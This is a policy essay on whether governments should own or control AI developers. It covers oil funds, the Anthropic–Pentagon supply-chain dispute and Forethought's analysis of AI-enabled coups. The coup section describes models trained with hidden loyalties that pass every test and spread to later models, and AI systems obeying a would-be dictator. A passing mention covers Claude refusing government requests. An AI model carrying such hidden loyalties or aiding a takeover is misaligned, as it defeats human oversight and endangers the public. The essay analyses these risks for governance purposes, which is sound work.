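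Since 2001 governments have followed a rule to spend, on average, no more than the fund's expected return after inflation. They first estimated this return at 4 per cent a year, and have used 3 per cent since 2017. They can spend more in a recession and less in a boom. Parliament votes on each year's transfer as part of the ordinary budget, so the money pays for schools, hospitals and pensions rather than direct payments to citizens.

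Norway's fund was worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, when *The Intelligence Curse* appeared. Three per cent of that is about $51 billion a year, or roughly $9,000 per resident. Norwegians still pay substantial income taxes and a value-added tax of 25 per cent on most goods, so the government has to justify its spending to people who pay for much of it.

Steinar Holden, a Norwegian economist quoted in the series, doubts how far other countries can copy this, because Norway's institutions came before its oil. A cross-country study by Masi and Ricciuti similarly found that most states became less democratic after they discovered oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. On this evidence, the United States would have a better chance of copying Norway than most oil producers, provided its institutions stayed sound as the revenue grew.

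### Alaska's dividend

Alaskans voted in 1976 to amend their constitution so that at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties and similar income would go into a permanent fund. The legislature can spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. A state-owned corporation invests the money in shares, bonds, property and other assets around the world.

The state paid the first dividend, of $1,000, in 1982. Every eligible resident, including children, receives the same amount. Governor Jay Hammond had wanted each resident to have a personal reason to stop politicians from raiding the fund, and this seems to have worked. In a 1999 advisory vote, more than 80 per cent of voters rejected a plan to use some of the earnings for general government spending.

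Oil also paid for most of Alaska's general spending, because the state had abolished its income tax in 1980 and has no state sales tax. When the oil price collapsed in 2014, the state ran large deficits. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, cutting each payment from about $2,050 to $1,022. A state senator and two former senators sued. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the legislature has to approve the dividend each year like any other spending, even though a law sets out a formula for it.

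The legislature passed a rule in 2018 that limits yearly withdrawals from the fund to about 5 per cent of its average value. The rule does not say how to divide the money between dividends and public services, so lawmakers argue about the split every year. In 2019 Governor Mike Dunleavy, who had promised voters a full dividend, vetoed more than $400 million of other spending, including a large part of the state university's funding. Opponents started a campaign to remove him from office.

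Alaska's dividend was $992 in 2020, $3,284 in 2022 (including a one-off energy payment) and $1,000 in 2025. Residents cannot plan around an amount that changes this much. Cuts also fall hardest on the poor, because a flat payment makes up more of their income. Economists at the University of Alaska estimated in 2016 that a $1,000 cut would push 12,000 to 15,000 residents below the poverty line. An income tax would have taken more from people who earned more, but it would have meant bringing back a tax that residents had not had to pay since 1980.

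### Funds that failed

Some funds failed because governments stopped paying in. Alberta, which produces most of Canada's oil, set up its Heritage Fund in the same year as Alaska's. The province deposited 30 per cent of its resource revenue at first, cut that to 15 per cent in the 1980s and stopped regular deposits in 1987. It also spent most of the fund's earnings. Alberta was a rich democracy with a competent civil service, but no constitutional rule required it to save, and residents received no regular cheques that might have led them to object.

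In 2000 the World Bank agreed to help finance an oil pipeline in Chad on condition that the government put 10 per cent of some of its oil income into a fund for future generations. Once the oil was flowing, the government decided it needed the money sooner, and parliament abolished the fund around the start of 2006. The World Bank suspended its lending but could not bring the fund back.

Venezuela set up a stabilisation fund in 1998 to save money when oil prices were high. The government soon changed the deposit rules and had nearly emptied the fund by 2003. In 2005 President Hugo Chávez created another fund, Fonden, which received about $100 billion over the following years. He could spend the money outside the ordinary budget, and the public saw little detail about where it went. Fonden paid for some public works, but outsiders could not easily check whether they were worth the cost.

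### Rules for a public AI fund

Together these cases suggest four conditions for an AI fund that benefits the public.

- **A separate fund.** AI income should go into a fund outside the ordinary budget, as Norway's oil income does, because money that ministers can spend at once will probably be gone by the next election. Kalash argues that the ministry that regulates AI or buys it should not hold the shares, and that the fund's votes should be capped or suspended. The fund should also be able to sell AI shares and buy others. If it held only AI companies, its income would collapse whenever they did.
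- **A fixed payout rule.** The rule should cover deposits and withdrawals, and also how much goes to dividends and how much to services. Alaska has no agreed rule on that last point, and Sanders's bill would leave it to Congress. Singapore limits what its government can spend to half the expected long-term return on most of its reserves, according to Nayebi.
- **Published accounts.** Norway's fund publishes its holdings and how it votes its shares. Any citizen or journalist can compare the payments with the rule. The Santiago Principles, an international code for state investment funds, ask for similar openness, but they are voluntary.
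- **Taxes kept in place.** A government that uses AI income to abolish income tax may find it very hard to bring the tax back, as Alaska has. It would also lose the yearly argument with taxpayers that the rentier theory thinks keeps governments honest.

A higher payout rate can give the public more money now but less later. Suppose a fund of $100 billion earns 4 per cent a year after inflation. A 5 per cent payout gives the public $5 billion in the first year, and a 3 per cent payout gives $3 billion. After 25 years both pay about $3.7 billion, because the fund paying 5 per cent has shrunk and the one paying 3 per cent has grown. After 50 years the 3 per cent payout is about $4.6 billion and the 5 per cent payout about $2.7 billion. Politicians facing an election within a few years have a reason to choose the higher rate.

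Todd Moss, a development economist, has suggested that governments pay resource income directly to citizens and then tax part of it back. If a government paid each adult $1,000 and took back $300, citizens would see the $300 leave their accounts and might ask what the government had done with it. Keeping the $300 from the start would save some administrative cost, but citizens would not see the money leave.

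## The case that elected governments should control powerful AI

Rules like Norway's can move AI money from the treasury to citizens, but they aren't a reason for the state to have that money or any say in what the companies build. People who want public control mostly give one of two reasons. The fair-share argument is that the public helped to build AI, so companies owe it part of the returns. The accountability argument is that voters should be able to remove the people who make decisions affecting a whole country. The first argument is about income rights and the second is about control rights, so someone can accept either one and reject the other.

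### The fair-share argument

The argument has three premises:

1. The public supplied research and data, and took on risk, without which today's AI would not exist.
2. Whoever supplies something essential to a profitable product should share in the profits.
3. The state is the right body to collect the public's share.

There is good evidence that the public contributed to the development of AI. The US Office of Naval Research helped to pay for the 1986 work of David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams on backpropagation, the method that developers still use to adjust a model's parameters. Canadian public money kept Hinton's research going when few companies were interested. Models learn from web pages, books and computer code that millions of people wrote. Many US states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. The public would also suffer much of the damage if a model helped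 someone to attack a power grid.

Defenders of the companies reply that the valuable steps came later. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind current language models, in 2017, and private investors have paid for the training since. They also argue that companies took nothing that was for sale, because governments published their research for anyone to use for free. But governments gave the research away to benefit the public widely, and only a few companies can afford to exploit it at this scale. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) add in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that AI relies heavily on precarious data work in poorer countries, while a few companies in rich countries capture the value.

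If the principle that essential suppliers should share in the profits applied to everyone, it would justify the state owning part of every bakery, because bakeries need public roads and workers who learned to read at public schools. Few people would accept that, and bakeries already pay for those things through ordinary taxes. A defender of the fair-share argument can answer that ordinary taxes miss most of the gains from AI, because the owners' wealth is in shares they have not sold. That is a good reason to change the tax system, but a weaker reason for the state to take shares in AI companies.

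The principle also does not determine how large the share should be. If a product could not exist without both public research and private investment, each could be credited with its whole value, and the credits would add up to 200 per cent. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 that splits the value equally in such cases. With two contributors the public would get half, as in Senator Bernie Sanders's bill. If public research, writers, engineers and investors all count separately, public research gets a quarter. The share depends on how one lists the contributors, so any percentage in a bill is a political choice.

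Even if the companies owe a debt, they may not owe it to a national treasury. Writers have their own claim to the data. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. That is a tenth of 1 per cent of the value investors later put on the company. People in every country wrote the training text, so a fund that paid only US residents would reward them partly for the work of Indians, Germans and Brazilians.

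Supporters can reply that no world treasury exists and that each government can collect something for its own people. Any country can tax sales within its borders, but in practice only the government with legal power over a company can make it hand over shares. O'Neill and colleagues want reforms that treat AI as a commons, a resource that people govern together. They blame the risks of AI on an economy built around growth, and a state that depended on AI dividends might push for growth as hard as private shareholders do.

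### Whether a fair share means ownership

The use of public research and data in AI supports a public claim to money, which a tax can satisfy as well as shares can. A landlord who rents a workshop to an inventor can expect rent but does not get to choose the inventions. If the government does take shares as payment for past contributions, they need not carry votes.

Governments have a stronger claim to equity in a company when public money is at risk. An investor who would lose money if a company failed normally gets part of the gain if it succeeds, and the economist Mariana Mazzucato argues that governments should ask for the same. She points to Tesla, which borrowed $465 million from the US Energy Department in 2010. The government held warrants to buy about 3 million shares at roughly $7.50 each, but they would lapse if Tesla repaid early. Tesla repaid in 2013, when its shares traded at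 around $90, so the government gave up a gain of about $250 million, almost half of what it lost when Solyndra, a solar-panel maker with a federal loan guarantee, went bankrupt.

A government can ask for warrants in return for its next grant or loan, and the company can refuse the money. If the government demanded shares for research it had already published for free, that would be a tax. The fair-share argument therefore supports taxing past gains and taking warrants in return for new funding, but not a takeover.

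In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders make a case for full government ownership that does not depend on AI being profitable. They argue that OpenAI and Anthropic might never make money, because a new model loses its value within months and open-source and Chinese competitors give away models almost as good. People would still miss the products, so Schneier and Sanders propose that if investors gave up, the government should take over the companies and split them in two. Public bodies like the national laboratories would develop the models, and utilities would run the computing for a regulated fee.

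A government can avoid paying full price for a successful company by buying a failed one. The US government did something similar with General Motors in 2009, when it put in about $50 billion and took 61 per cent of the company that came out of bankruptcy. It had lost more than $10 billion by the time it sold its last shares in 2013. But it always meant to sell its stake, whereas Schneier and Sanders want a permanent public service.

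Running costs would be much harder to avoid. OpenAI's revenue and losses in the third quarter of 2026 imply adjusted costs of about $21 billion for the quarter, or $84 billion a year. That is more than two-fifths of the $200 billion that Schneier and Sanders say Congress spends on research and development. Schneier and Sanders would cut these costs by paying civil-service salaries and ending rival companies' duplicate training runs. Lower pay might drive away the researchers who make the laboratories worth saving, though fewer private companies would be hiring in a crash.

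Anthropic's shares closed 17 per cent above the offer price on their first day of trading in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. OpenAI has had more trouble raising money, but investors still value it highly. Several readers of Schneier's blog objected to another part of the plan, the assumption that a government in charge of the models would use them for the public good. One expected authoritarian control under the present administration. Schneier and Sanders rely on democratic oversight to prevent that, so their proposal depends on the accountability argument.

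### The accountability argument

The accountability argument starts from the claim that decisions about powerful AI affect a whole nation. A model that finds software flaws can protect hospitals or help someone attack them, and an army that lets software choose targets has changed how it wages war. Banks, drug companies and newspapers also make decisions that affect a whole nation, and democracies leave most of them in private hands, but those industries work under laws written specifically for them. AI companies still make many of the choices that a statute would normally settle, as Anthropic did when it withheld Mythos from general release.

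Supporters then argue that people whom voters can remove should make such decisions. Constitutions do not apply this principle consistently, because they put some decisions out of elected leaders' reach, which is why judges have secure posts and governments cannot simply close a critical newspaper. Supporters can answer that legislators wrote those limits, and that voters have never agreed to let a software company add its own.

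Voters cannot dismiss a company's chief executive. Executives do face courts, customers and investors, but none of these represents the public as a whole, so this is a fairly weak objection to government control. A stronger objection is that voters have only loose control over governments. They choose a president every four years, cannot see classified programmes, and cast one vote on hundreds of issues at once. Defenders of government control can say that loose control is better than none, and that a legislature can question officials and cut off funding between elections.

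### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the US military and Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, tested these claims. Most of the facts are undisputed, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had a special version with looser rules. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

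That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that kill without a person making the decision. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means to stop it.

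Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, said the company had never objected to any particular operation, and offered to help officials move to another supplier.

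Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He said that the President and the people would decide the fate of the armed forces, not "unelected tech executives". The government's one piece of evidence directly on this point comes from Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks. He says that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders suggested that officials phone the company in real time when they needed an exception. Had the Pentagon agreed, executives who don't answer to voters would have been ruling on individual military cases.

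On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either declare it a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services, on the ground that they were essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth ordered that the company be designated a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with it, even on work unrelated to defence.

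The formal designation followed in early March under two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. They reached opposite results.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law in question | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose conduct counts as a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate it |
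| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Designation upheld, two votes to one |
| Position in late November | Injunction in force | Anthropic's request for a rehearing undecided |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against protected speech and had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand. The government's written justification for its three actions was a four-page memo dated after two of them. In the memo, the government warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a war, but it has since conceded that the company has no access to the model once the military has it. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

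The appeals court in Washington deferred more to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in a military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that in the September ruling, the majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that whether the law applies depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains limits into Claude, and the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that those limits would stop the model from doing permitted work.

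Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the majority relied partly on occasions when Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since fixed those problems. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

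The two rulings can both stand because the laws differ, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it on defence work, but the rest of the government can still buy it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider. It argues that the majority turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

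The government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to take the case, because it has overturned panel rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

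### Who answered to voters

Hegseth was right that nobody elected Amodei, but Hegseth is also unelected. The President appointed him and can dismiss him. Trump cannot stand for a third term, so voters can no longer reward or punish him at the ballot box, though they were able to change Congress in November.

The phrase "all lawful uses" gives elected lawmakers less control than it appears to, because Congress has left much of this area open. Where Congress has not decided, "lawful" largely means whatever the executive chooses to do. The main US rules on autonomous weapons, which call for appropriate human judgement over the use of force, are in a Pentagon directive that the department can rewrite. Agencies have also been able to buy Americans' personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant. The House of Representatives passed a bill to restrict this in 2024, but the Senate did not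 take it up.

Anthropic controlled its own product but had no veto over the military. At the February meeting Hegseth said that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. If every frontier developer insisted on the same limits, together they would have something close to a veto, and the case for a law to override them would be much stronger.

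Judge Lin distinguished the Pentagon's right to choose its suppliers from its attempt to cut Anthropic off from other customers, which the government had treated as one. The Pentagon was free to drop Anthropic and answer to Congress for that choice. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business because of the exclusion. A company worth over $1 trillion can survive that and pay for two lawsuits, but a smaller supplier would probably have signed.

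The public learned about the disagreement because a private company could refuse and say so. If its engineers had worked in a state laboratory, their objection would most likely have stayed in a classified memo.

The accountability argument fits release decisions better than refusals to sell. When officials restricted Fable 5 in June, they were concerned about harm to people who had no contract with Anthropic and no way to bargain with it. Regulators routinely protect third parties like these. The argument therefore makes a good case for Congress to write rules on which models companies may release and how the state may use them. It gives much less support to an executive that sets the limits alone, and neither approach requires the state to own a developer.

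### How control of AI could help a small group seize power

The main objection to state control is that it could remove the private checks on the people running the state. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, explains how this could happen. It was published by Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI.

Anyone who wants to seize power has always needed other people's help. Soldiers have to obey and officials have to carry out orders, and some refuse. In December 2024 South Korea's elected president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many soldiers were visibly reluctant to use force, legislators got inside and voted the decree down within hours, and Yoon later lost his office. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI able to replace soldiers and officials would remove this protection, in three ways:

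- A head of government could staff the army and the civil service with AI systems that obey him personally. A system built to follow the chain of command would have no reason to stop at an illegal order unless its designers had given it one.
- Someone who helps to train the systems could give them a hidden loyalty that passes every test and takes effect later. Because developers use AI to build newer AI, the loyalty could spread from one generation of models to the next.
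- A few people could have sole access to the most capable models. With the equivalent of thousands of expert hackers, strategists and propagandists, they could plan a takeover that nobody else could match or even detect.

The two uses that Anthropic refused fit this account closely. Autonomous weapons replace soldiers who might disobey, and mass surveillance finds people who might organise resistance. There is no evidence that the Pentagon wanted either to prevent disobedience or resistance, but a future government would inherit whatever the Pentagon built.

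Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also worry about company leaders, who could use the same three routes without winning an election. Their recommendations apply to both company leaders and elected ones. They say developers should train models to refuse to help with coups and let outsiders check the models for hidden loyalties. Governments should buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure that no single person can direct enough of it to take power. They advise against merging development into one project unless it is necessary to reduce some other danger.

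No one has attempted a coup of this kind, and current AI cannot replace an army. The argument relies on a series of plausible steps, and its strength depends on how much of the work of soldiers and officials AI comes to do. But the safeguards would be hard to add after a government had gained exclusive control.

The check that private companies provide is easy to overstate. Suppose each developer would independently refuse an unlawful request nine times out of ten. With one developer, plotters have a 10 per cent chance of getting help. With four, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 per cent. If one willing supplier is enough, more companies make the plot easier, much as the Pentagon could turn from Anthropic to OpenAI. If the plotters need all four, the chance falls to one in 10,000.

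Having several AI developers protects people mainly because, if one developer's model is used in an attack, the others can use comparable models to detect it, defend against it and tell the public. This protection weakens if one company pulls far ahead, or if the government can cut the others off from chips, customers or staff.

### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single centralised effort with several competing ones. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can do. The essay weighs three effects:

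- Racing: a merger would end the competition that tempts Western companies to neglect safety. It might also alarm China and make the race between the two countries faster. Forethought is unsure which effect is larger.
- Security: one project is easier to guard and could have military-grade protection, but foreign spies would concentrate on it. Again the balance is unclear.
- Concentration of power: a single project would give a few people control of the most powerful technology in the world, with no comparable developer outside to check them.

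Forethought tentatively opposes a single project, mostly because it would concentrate power. It thinks improving whichever arrangement emerges is more useful than pushing for centralisation.

Barnett and Scher (2025) reach a similar view from a different starting point in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers advanced AI likely to cause human extinction if development continues on its present course. They rated four futures by their own judgement. "Lock-in" here means the world gets stuck with a harmful order, such as a permanent dictatorship.

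| Future | Losing control of AI | Misuse by criminals or terrorists | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International ability to halt AI, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, much as in 2025 | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Rival states deter each other by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

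By these ratings, a US national project does better than light regulation only on misuse, because fewer people would have access to dangerous models. It does worse on war and lock-in. Barnett and Scher's preferred option still needs strong governments, since only states could monitor large computing centres and enforce a halt. They want governments to be able to stop AI development, and they advise against racing to lead it.

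Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for government control of superintelligence in his 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. He thought start-ups could not protect their secrets from Chinese spies and that superintelligence would bring too much military power to leave to any chief executive. The US government, he argued, at least has a chain of command and a constitution that has lasted more than two centuries. He forecast some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, perhaps run with private companies as the Pentagon works with Lockheed Martin.

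By December 2026 the project Aschenbrenner predicted did not exist, although his deadline had not passed. He was right that security officials would become much more involved. The government had gained early access to models and influence over releases while the companies stayed private. According to The Cairo Review, outright takeover would become a serious option only after a crisis or if such milder controls failed.

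The Manhattan Project, the usual model for such an effort, is a poor example of accountability. Harry Truman was vice president for nearly three months without knowing what it was building, and learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. Congress approved the money, but only a few members knew its purpose. After the war, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the work from the army to a civilian commission and set up a joint committee of both houses with unusually strong oversight powers. A state AI project would need something similar from the start, because a takeover could be complete before Congress had written the law.

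The words "potential nationalization" in Senator Blackburn's draft come from an earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. Their bill would set up a testing programme for advanced AI in the Energy Department. If superintelligence seemed likely, officials would have to give Congress options for preventing or managing it, and the bill names nationalisation as one possibility. The bill would not authorise a takeover, so Congress would have to pass another law, which would have to settle who ran the developer and who could inspect it.

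## The case that state control reduces or politicises the benefits

Even if Congress settles who runs a nationalised AI developer and who inspects it, the public could end up with less useful AI than before. Critics of state control expect this because they think state owners weaken the incentive to innovate, officials favour their political friends, a government cannot fairly regulate a company it owns, and the best researchers leave. Much of the American criticism comes from free-market think tanks, which often treat a full takeover and a small shareholding as the same thing, although they would affect a developer very differently.

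### Weaker incentives to innovate

The economists Oliver Hart and Sanford Grossman defined ownership as the right to make the decisions that a contract doesn't cover. Hart later applied this idea to public services in *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997), which examines when a government should run a service itself and when it should pay a private company to run it. The paper's main example is prisons.

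In this model, the person who runs the service can put effort into two things that the contract does not mention: cutting costs, which also lowers quality, and improving quality. A private owner can cut costs without permission and keep the whole saving. To get paid for better quality, the owner has to bargain with the government, and the two sides split the gain equally. A state manager needs permission for both and is in a weaker position to bargain, because the government can hire someone else to carry out part of any good idea.

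Suppose a government wants an AI system to check benefit claims, and the contract does not say how thoroughly to test it. Lighter testing would save $10 million but cause extra errors costing $8 million, and working out how to do it would take effort worth $4 million. Improving accuracy would take effort worth $6 million and bring a benefit of $20 million after production costs. Suppose also that the government could get half the benefit of an idea without the manager if the manager is replaceable, and none of it otherwise.

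| | Lighter testing | Better accuracy | Result for the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best choice for the country | No, it loses $2 million overall | Yes, it gains $14 million overall | $14 million gain |
| Private owner | Yes, to save $10 million for $4 million of effort | Yes, to earn $10 million for $6 million of effort | $12 million gain |
| Replaceable state manager | No, it would earn $0.5 million for $4 million of effort | No, it would earn $5 million for $6 million of effort | No gain |
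| Irreplaceable state manager | No, it would earn $1 million for $4 million of effort | Yes, to earn $10 million for $6 million of effort | $14 million gain |

The private owner cuts costs too far, and the replaceable state manager doesn't innovate. With these numbers, the lack of innovation does more damage. If accuracy could not be improved, the private owner would leave the country $2 million worse off and the state manager would do no harm. Hart and colleagues conclude that private provision always costs less, but its quality may be better or worse. State ownership works best when cost cuts badly damage quality and either there is little left to invent or the staff are hard to replace.

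Hart and colleagues think governments should buy weapons from private companies, because innovation matters a great deal and a contract can specify how a weapon must perform. They would keep the armed forces public, because a government can dismiss a general it suspects of treason but would have to wait for a private army to break its contract before dismissing it, which might be too late.

Frontier AI has something in common with both weapons and hospitals. Innovation matters as much as it does in weapons, and users can compare chatbots and switch, so a company that visibly cuts quality can lose customers. But users cannot tell whether a developer skipped a test for dangerous abilities, much as patients cannot tell whether a hospital saved money on their care, and the victims of a hacking tool may not be customers at all.

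Suppose lighter testing would cause $30 million of damage instead of $8 million. In the model, the government and the company can both see this, so the government would pay the company to keep testing. If the government could not see it, the company would cut testing, and the country would be $10 million worse off than if nobody had tried either project, even after the gain from better accuracy. The model therefore supports leaving development to private companies while public inspectors check their safety work. The case for a takeover is stronger if inspectors cannot find out what a developer is doing, or if a developer becomes powerful enough to threaten the state as a private army could.

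The model also assumes that the government is the only customer and acts in the public interest. Frontier developers have many other customers.

### The record of state-owned companies

In most studies that compare state and private companies, the private ones perform better. The best-known review is Megginson and Netter's *From State to Market* (2001). One study it covers followed 23 international airlines from 1973 to 1983. Full private ownership added an estimated 1.6 to 2 per cent a year to long-run productivity growth, so after ten years a private airline would be about a fifth more productive than an otherwise identical state one. Another study compared 35 government-funded and 57 privately funded Arctic expeditions between 1818 and 1909. The private expeditions made most of the major discoveries, and the public ones accounted for most of the ships and lives lost.

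A common explanation for the weaker performance of state companies is that they can rely on the government to cover their losses, so their managers have less to fear from failure. In the three years after 1990, the Polish government stopped bailing out state manufacturers and opened markets to imports, and the manufacturers improved markedly before any large-scale privatisation. State ownership seems to do less harm when government funding is limited and companies face real competition.

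More recently, *Quantifying the role of state enterprises* (2024), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), found that state manufacturers receive more subsidies than private competitors and still tend to do worse financially. Yet the number of state-owned companies among the world's 500 largest by revenue rose from 34 in 2000 to 126 in 2023, according to the OECD's *Ownership and Governance of State‑Owned Enterprises 2024* (2024). China's state companies account for much of that rise, but a company can grow very large on cheap state loans without being efficient.

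Selection bias makes these comparisons less reliable, because governments do not choose at random which companies to own. They often own companies in industries where markets work badly, or give their companies duties that lose money, such as keeping a remote railway line open, which makes state ownership look worse than it is. Megginson and Netter point out that governments also tend to sell their healthiest companies first, so privatised companies may look good because they were already doing well.

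One study in their review dealt with this bias better than most. It compared earlier and later privatisations among 506 medium-sized manufacturers in the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland. Privatisation still helped, but it raised revenue more than it cut costs, and the gains came mainly at companies bought by outsiders. In most of the former Soviet Union, research has found no statistically significant benefit from privatisation. So bias probably explains some, but not all, of the measured advantage of private ownership.

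Profit is also a doubtful measure, because a privatised monopoly can earn more by overcharging its customers. Few of the older studies checked for this. *State-Owned Enterprises in Developed Market Economies* (Del Bo, Florio and colleagues, 2025) reviews the past two decades of comparisons using welfare economics, which counts a company's effects on everyone as well as its earnings. By that standard, a state AI developer that made no money but gave every school a good free tutor might be a success.

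Most American proposals involve part-ownership by the state, and the evidence on it is mixed. A 1989 study of the 500 largest companies outside the United States found that part-state companies were no more profitable than wholly state-owned ones. The same researchers later found that part-state companies in Canada did better than wholly state-owned ones, though worse than private ones. A 2024 World Bank paper by Sanchez-Navarro also found better results where private investors owned part of the company and where managers were more independent of the state. State companies were better at keeping jobs in the first year of the pandemic.

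The closest precedent for a passive stake is from the Second World War, when the US government took over German and Japanese shareholdings in 17 American companies. It held between 35 and 100 per cent of their shares, in some cases for more than twenty years. Researchers found that the companies performed no significantly differently from private competitors, although they could match only five of them with suitable rivals. The companies faced competition, and the government had no aim beyond selling them well. Under the same conditions, a small, non-voting stake in an AI developer would probably do little harm.

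### Apollo and the Manhattan Project

Supporters of a state project can point to engineering successes such as the Manhattan Project, which produced an atomic bomb within three years of the army taking charge, and the Apollo programme, which landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969, eight years after President Kennedy set the goal.

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme both relied heavily on private organisations. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. NASA's contractors employed about 377,000 people in 1965, more than ten times its own staff. Both programmes were therefore closer to government contracting than to a nationalised industry, and the contractors went on competing for other work.

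They also had a goal that anyone could check, such as whether a bomb exploded, so the government could judge the result without trusting the managers. The government was the only customer, and it paid almost whatever the work cost. NASA received more than 4 per cent of federal spending in 1966. The same share today would be about $300 billion a year, more than three times OpenAI's current rate of spending. Congress began to cut NASA's budget well before the first landing, and the last astronauts left the Moon in 1972.

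A state AI project with a definite aim, such as finding the flaws in the software that runs the power grid, could work in the same way. Running a service for a billion people who want different things would be harder, because officials would have no test of whether they had succeeded. Japan's government tried something closer to this in 1982, when it set out to build a new generation of computers for AI. The ten-year project cost more than 50 billion yen and trained many researchers, but the industry went in another direction and few companies bought the machines.

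The R Street Institute, a think tank committed to free markets and limited government, argues that the main danger of nationalising AI is that officials would have to choose which technical approaches to develop, whereas competing companies can try many and drop the ones that fail. It cites the internet as proof that industries flourish when people can experiment without permission. But the US military paid for the network that the internet grew from, and public money supported it for more than two decades before commercial use took off in the 1990s. The state was good at funding this research before it had a market, although private companies were better at finding uses for it.

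### Political favouritism

Officials who control a company can use it to please voters, donors or the President. R Street quotes the OECD's warning that state companies can become "conduits for political finance, patronage, and personal or related-party enrichment". R Street also points to the golden share that kept U.S. Steel's Granite City works running. The company had promised to keep paying the workers even if the plant stopped, according to the Cato Institute's *Trump Administration's Equity Portfolio Reaches 34 Deals*, but the government insisted on production.

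R Street worries most about speech. People ask AI models about elections, wars and the government itself, so a ministry with influence over an AI company could press it to make the answers more flattering. Users might never notice, because each person sees only their own conversation.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, adds that AI companies are helping to bring this about. In *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*, it criticises OpenAI's proposal for a public wealth fund and claims that a government share in profits "inevitably becomes government participation in direction". This claim is too strong, because the US corporate tax already gives the government about a fifth of a company's taxable profits without any say in its products, and the wartime shareholdings lasted for decades without obvious harm.

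The institute's broader fear is harder to dismiss. When the same government is a company's regulator, biggest customer and shareholder, managers may do what officials want without being asked.

Favouritism doesn't depend on ownership, though. R Street's own example of a threat to speech is Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of a war and jokes about Trump. The government owned none of those broadcasters, and it owned no part of Anthropic when it tried to cut the company off from military contractors. In both cases, officials had wide discretion and a grievance. A law that limited that discretion would do more to prevent favouritism than a ban on government shareholdings.

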